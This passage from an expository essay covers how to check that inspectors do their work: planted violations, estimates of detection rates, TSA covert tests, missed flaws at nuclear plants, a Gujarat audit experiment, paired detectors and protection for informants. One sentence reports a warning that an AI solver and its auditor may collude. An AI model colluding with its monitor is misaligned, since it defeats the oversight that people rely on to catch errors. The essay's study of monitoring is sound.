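Bob does equally well in all three rows, so slightly higher payments make honest counting his best choice. If Ann raises both payments by 10%, he keeps 1.2 by counting and 1.1 by guessing.

For Bob to prefer counting to always reporting that the till is right, the payments must satisfy

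**share of planted violations × payment for finding one > cost of a check**

Real violations met the same condition in the ticket game, because the evasion rate of 2.5% times the fine of 60 equalled the 1.5 that a check cost. Planted evaders could therefore replace real ones as the reason to keep checking. If the city sent people without tickets on 3% of trips and credited the operator 60 for each one caught, checks would pay for themselves even if every real passenger bought a ticket.

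Ann can take money less often if she pays more for each discovery. If she takes it on one night in 100, she has to pay Bob more than 100 times what counting costs him for each correct report of a mismatch. If she can pay at most 50 times that cost, she has to take money on more than one night in 50. She can't stop altogether, because Bob would then know the right answer without counting. With large enough payments, an employer can make violations as rare as she likes and still have a diligent inspector, but she can't eliminate them.

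Ann does not also need somebody to watch for the other ways Bob could cut corners. Suppose he finds a quicker method than counting. If it would lead to different reports in some situation that Ann can arrange, she can arrange that situation now and then and make his pay depend on what he reports. If the reports would be the same in every situation, the quicker method catches as many thefts as counting does, and she has no reason to object. Rahman bases his general theorem on this distinction to avoid an endless chain of inspectors inspecting inspectors.

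The theorem assumes that Ann keeps her side of the contract and that Bob cares only about money and effort. Not all real employees are like Bob. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports a field experiment that varied the rate of monitoring. Some employees behaved like calculating cheaters, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the changes. Many inspectors would probably do honest work without planted violations, but their employer may not know which ones.

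Bob must also not learn the answer from anyone else. In Rahman's model, an employer sometimes secretly tells a worker, Friday, to shirk. A monitor, Robinson, has to report whether Friday worked. If Friday reveals his instructions, both can avoid work. Rahman finds payments that give Friday no reason to reveal them for free, but the payments can't stop Robinson from buying the information. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers a chain of guardians with no ethical motives, each of whom can make a corrupt deal with the next. He concludes that no one guards the guardians if rewards and punishments are limited. Agarwal and colleagues warn that an AI solver and its auditor may collude too.

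If Ann followed the contract literally, Bob would lose his pay for reporting a waiter's theft, because Ann had taken nothing that night. This never happens in the model, where nobody steals without instructions. In practice, an employer should also pay for reports of real violations once somebody has confirmed them.

### Estimating the detection probability

Planted, or seeded, violations also measure how often an inspector catches what is there. Suppose his employer hides 30 of them among his ordinary checks and he catches 27. The estimate of D is 0.9, with a 95% interval of about 0.73 to 0.98. If 300 other checks found nothing, the rule of three, adjusted for misses, puts the violation rate below 3/(300 × 0.9), or 1.1%. At the lower end of the interval for D, the bound is 3/(300 × 0.73), or about 1.4%. (This combines two cautious figures, so it isn't an exact 95% bound.)

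| Planted violations caught | 95% interval for D | Bound from 300 clean checks, at the lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.56–1.00 | 1.8% |
| 27 of 30 | 0.73–0.98 | 1.4% |
| 90 of 100 | 0.82–0.95 | 1.2% |

A few dozen plants are enough for most purposes. Even perfect detection would only lower the bound to 1%, so an inspector needs more ordinary checks to get below that.

The analyst in the second section, whose detector might have been blind, would learn a lot by planting a single violation. After ten clean years, she put the probability of a real violation at 17.6%. If the detector then caught the planted violation, she could rule out blindness, and the probability would drop to 0.04%. If it missed five planted violations in a row, the probability would rise to 29%, almost what it was before the ten clean years.

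Unless the inspector in the example knew which checks were planted, the 300 clean reports also show that he doesn't call everything a violation.

Rahman lists many organisations that already use the method. Airport security managers project images of bombs onto X-ray screens, and American government investigators have smuggled nuclear material across the border to test the guards. Police departments in Oakland and New York left wallets with marked money near officers to see whether the officers would turn in the wallets.

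### Fake weapons at airports

In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover agents had carried fake weapons through checkpoints at major American airports in 67 of 70 tests (Inserra, 2015, *TSA Failures Point to Need for Private Airport Security*). Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners had therefore stopped 3, which puts their detection rate D at about 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 12%. If screeners detecting weapons at that rate checked 300 passengers and found none, the record would rule out only that more than about 23% of passengers were armed.

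The official report was not public, so outsiders couldn't see how the agents had hidden the weapons. That May, John Roth, the inspector general responsible for the tests, had told Congress that such results were classified, according to The Washington Times (2015). In testimony that November, Roth (2015) described tests at eight airports of different sizes as "disappointing and troubling". He said that the results were consistent at every airport and that technology, procedures and people had all failed.

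The testers at these eight airports were auditors with no special training. A skilled attacker would presumably find it at least as easy to get through, so the auditors' success is convincing evidence of weak screening. If they had failed, that would have been less convincing evidence of strong screening, because screeners who can stop an amateur may not be able to stop an expert.

### Easy plants and hard violations

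The method's main weakness is that planted violations may be easier to find than real ones. According to *Nuclear Inspections* (Lochbaum, 2014), ultrasonic inspections at the North Anna nuclear plant in Virginia missed at least five flaws in a steam generator in March 2012. The workers had trained on a mock-up that differed from the real equipment, and the differences caused problems in taking and interpreting the readings. The workers might well have scored high on a test that used the same mock-up.

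Suppose inspectors catch 27 of 30 flaws in a mock-up but only 30% of those in real equipment. Then 300 clean inspections put an upper limit of 3.3% on the rate of flaws, three times the 1.1% calculated from the mock-up's detection rate. Adding flaws to the mock-up would make the estimate of its detection rate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

Other cases Lochbaum describes show how the difference can arise. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, workers in 2008 used a probe that could miss a crack if the signal bounced off at an angle. In 2013 a probe with a wider view found several flaws, one of them nearly 16 inches long. The 2008 method could have found every crack in a test where all the planted cracks faced the probe.

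Planted violations should appear in ordinary work without warning. Examiners who know they are taking a test may treat every odd signal as a flaw, whereas in years of routine work they get used to dismissing them as harmless. At the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, for example, signs of two large cracks were visible in the results from 1999 and 2005, but the examiners took them for noise or something else harmless. By the time workers discovered the cracks in 2007, one extended 74% of the way through the weld.

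An employer can also plant copies of violations that came to light in other ways, or pay a separate team for every planted violation that gets past the inspectors. Neither helps with a method of cheating that nobody has thought of. Testing treaty inspectors is harder because nobody can plant a violation in a foreign state without either getting its help or taking a serious diplomatic risk. The inspectors can practise elsewhere, as the CTBTO does in Namibia, but they may do worse against a state that is really hiding something.

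Planting violations frequently also makes most alarms drills. If 5% of checks contain a planted violation and 0.1% contain a real one, about 98% of correct alarms are drills, and guards may respond slowly to the real ones. To avoid this, the employer should reveal that an alarm was a drill only after the guards have responded.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An employer can have somebody repeat part of the inspector's work instead of planting violations. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment that tested this with 473 factories, most of them textile plants, in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required factories with a high potential for pollution to have outside auditors measure their emissions. The factories chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees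 ($510) on average. A thorough audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably didn't take all the samples.

In 2009 and 2010 the researchers changed the system for 233 of the factories. They assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' visits, usually within days. The auditors knew that this might happen but not when. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more than the others. The remaining 240 factories kept the old system.

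*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a research summary by the same team, shows how misleading the old audits were. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while repeat measurements found that 59% did. Even if every reported violation was real, the auditors reported only about one in eight violations. They recorded nearly three quarters of factories as just below the limit, but the repeat measurements found only 19% in that range.

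Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The reform reduced this by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better people.

The factories cut their emissions in response, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop came from lower water pollution and from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Yet auditors reported readings 50% to 70% higher than under the old system. A regulator with only the audit reports would have thought the reform had made pollution worse. Gujarat adopted the reform in January 2015.

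Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) found that auditors falsified reports most often for the pollutants most likely to bring a penalty, even under the new system. They also found signs that paying for accuracy helped by itself, but that evidence comes from comparing the two years, not from the random assignment. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't otherwise separate their effects.

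In another part of the project, retired officials made extra inspections at randomly chosen factories, raising the average from about two inspections a year to four. Duflo and colleagues report that the inspectors cited more violations, but the preliminary estimate was that pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that factories took little notice because several steps still lay between an inspection and a penalty.

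Repeat checks have limits. The college staff used the same technology and procedures as the auditors, so they could expose auditors who lied or skipped the work, but not a flaw in the measurement method. They also had nothing to check when a factory filed no audit. Between 26% and 36% of the factories in each group filed none in a given year, often without punishment.

### Two detectors

A second detector that works differently can reveal some of the violations the first one misses, and the overlap between the violations each finds gives an estimate of how many both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

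Suppose one detector finds 20 violations, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The first detector found 10 of the second one's 15, so its D is about two thirds. If it catches two thirds of all violations and caught 20, there must be about 30:

**estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30**

Together the detectors found 25 different violations, so they probably missed about 5.

This works only if a violation that escapes one detector is no more likely than others to escape the second. If there are 20 clumsy violations that both detectors always catch and 80 careful ones that neither can detect, both detectors catch the same 20, and the formula estimates a total of 20 when there are 100.

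The formula also fails when both detectors find nothing, because it becomes zero times zero divided by zero. The inspector can still use planted violations to estimate D for the pair, but the estimate depends on how closely the plants resemble real violations. Suppose each detector catches 20 of 40 plants. If their misses are independent, both miss about 10 plants, and the pair has a D of 75%. If both miss the same 18, the pair has a D of only 55%, hardly better than the 50% of one detector alone.

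### Random visits, challenges and informants

Inspectors can choose sites at random or go where they suspect a violation. In arms control, a visit based on suspicion is called a challenge inspection. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sites break a rule and a visit always finds a violation. Fifty random visits have a 40% chance of finding at least one violator. If suspicions are right one time in five, ten challenge inspections have an 89% chance.

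Random visits nevertheless make a clean record easier to interpret. Fifty clean random visits put the share of violators among all 1,000 sites below about 6%. Ten clean challenges show that ten suspicions were wrong, but they provide little evidence about the other 990 sites. Challenges also create more friction, because even if one suspicion in five is right, eight of ten challenges go to innocent parties.

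Suspicions often come from informants, who need protection. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies a violator who can threaten to punish the person who reports him. If the authorities investigate after every complaint and never otherwise, the violator can infer from an investigation that somebody reported him. Potential informants foresee this and keep quiet, and the lack of complaints then looks like compliance.

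Authorities can protect informants by also visiting some sites that nobody complained about. Suppose informants complain about 5 of 100 sites, and the authorities visit those 5 and 19 others at random. If a violator who is visited assumes that somebody informed on him, he has only a 21% chance of being right. This protection requires 19 extra visits, which also serve as random inspections.

| Method | Cost in money | What must stay secret | False alarms |
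|---|---|---|---|
| Planted violations | Making the plants, rewarding their discovery, repairing any damage | Which violations are plants | Many alarms are drills |
| Repeat checks | A second visit to some sites | Which visits somebody will repeat | Real changes between visits can look like lies |
| Random inspections | Many visits to parties that comply | Dates and places, until the visit | More visits bring more of them |
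| Challenge inspections | Fewer visits, but also the work of finding suspects | Often the source of the suspicion | Many challenges may go to innocent parties |
| Two detectors | Up to twice the equipment and staff | Each detector's results, until both have reported | Nearly twice as many if either can raise an alarm |
| Protected informants | Rewards, legal protection and extra visits | Who informed | Mistaken or malicious reports |

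### Publishing the detection probability

Inspectorates usually publish how many violations they found. To interpret a zero, readers also need to know how many checks there were, how the inspectorate chose them and how many planted violations it caught. A useful report could be this short: "We found no violations in 300 randomly chosen checks. We caught 27 of 30 planted violations, so the violation rate is probably below 1.4%." If another inspectorate also found nothing in 300 checks but caught only 3 of 30 planted violations, the same calculation would give an upper bound of about 47%.

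The figures should cover each kind of violation separately, because averages can hide a weakness, as they did for the AI monitors. The report should also give the numbers of false alarms, alarms still under investigation and missing reports.

Publishing test results takes little extra work once the tests exist, but violators can read them too. In the earlier treaty example, the deterrence threshold was 0.8. An inspectorate that proved it had D = 0.9 would deter a state that had thought D was below the threshold, while one that admitted to D = 0.5 would encourage a state that had thought D was above it. Weak inspectorates therefore have more reason than strong ones to keep their results secret, so an outsider should treat a failure to publish as some evidence of weakness. It isn't proof, because even a strong inspectorate may not want to reveal which kinds of violation it misses.

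One compromise is to publish an overall figure and give the details only to people who can fix the problems. In the United States, even those people can lose access. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a recent covert test of airport checkpoints, done after a 2025 change let passengers keep their shoes on. Investigators questioned whether scanners could detect threats hidden in shoes. The Department of Homeland Security classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited it to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. Five months after the report, the inspector general was still waiting for TSA's formal response, which was due within 90 days.

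An inspectorate that publishes its score on planted violations has a reason to make the violations easy to find or to train its staff on that kind alone. Someone outside the inspectorate should therefore design the tests and change them regularly. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) identified deficiencies in its own covert testing process in 2015. In 2017, covert tests by the inspector general's office found deficiencies in the screeners' performance.
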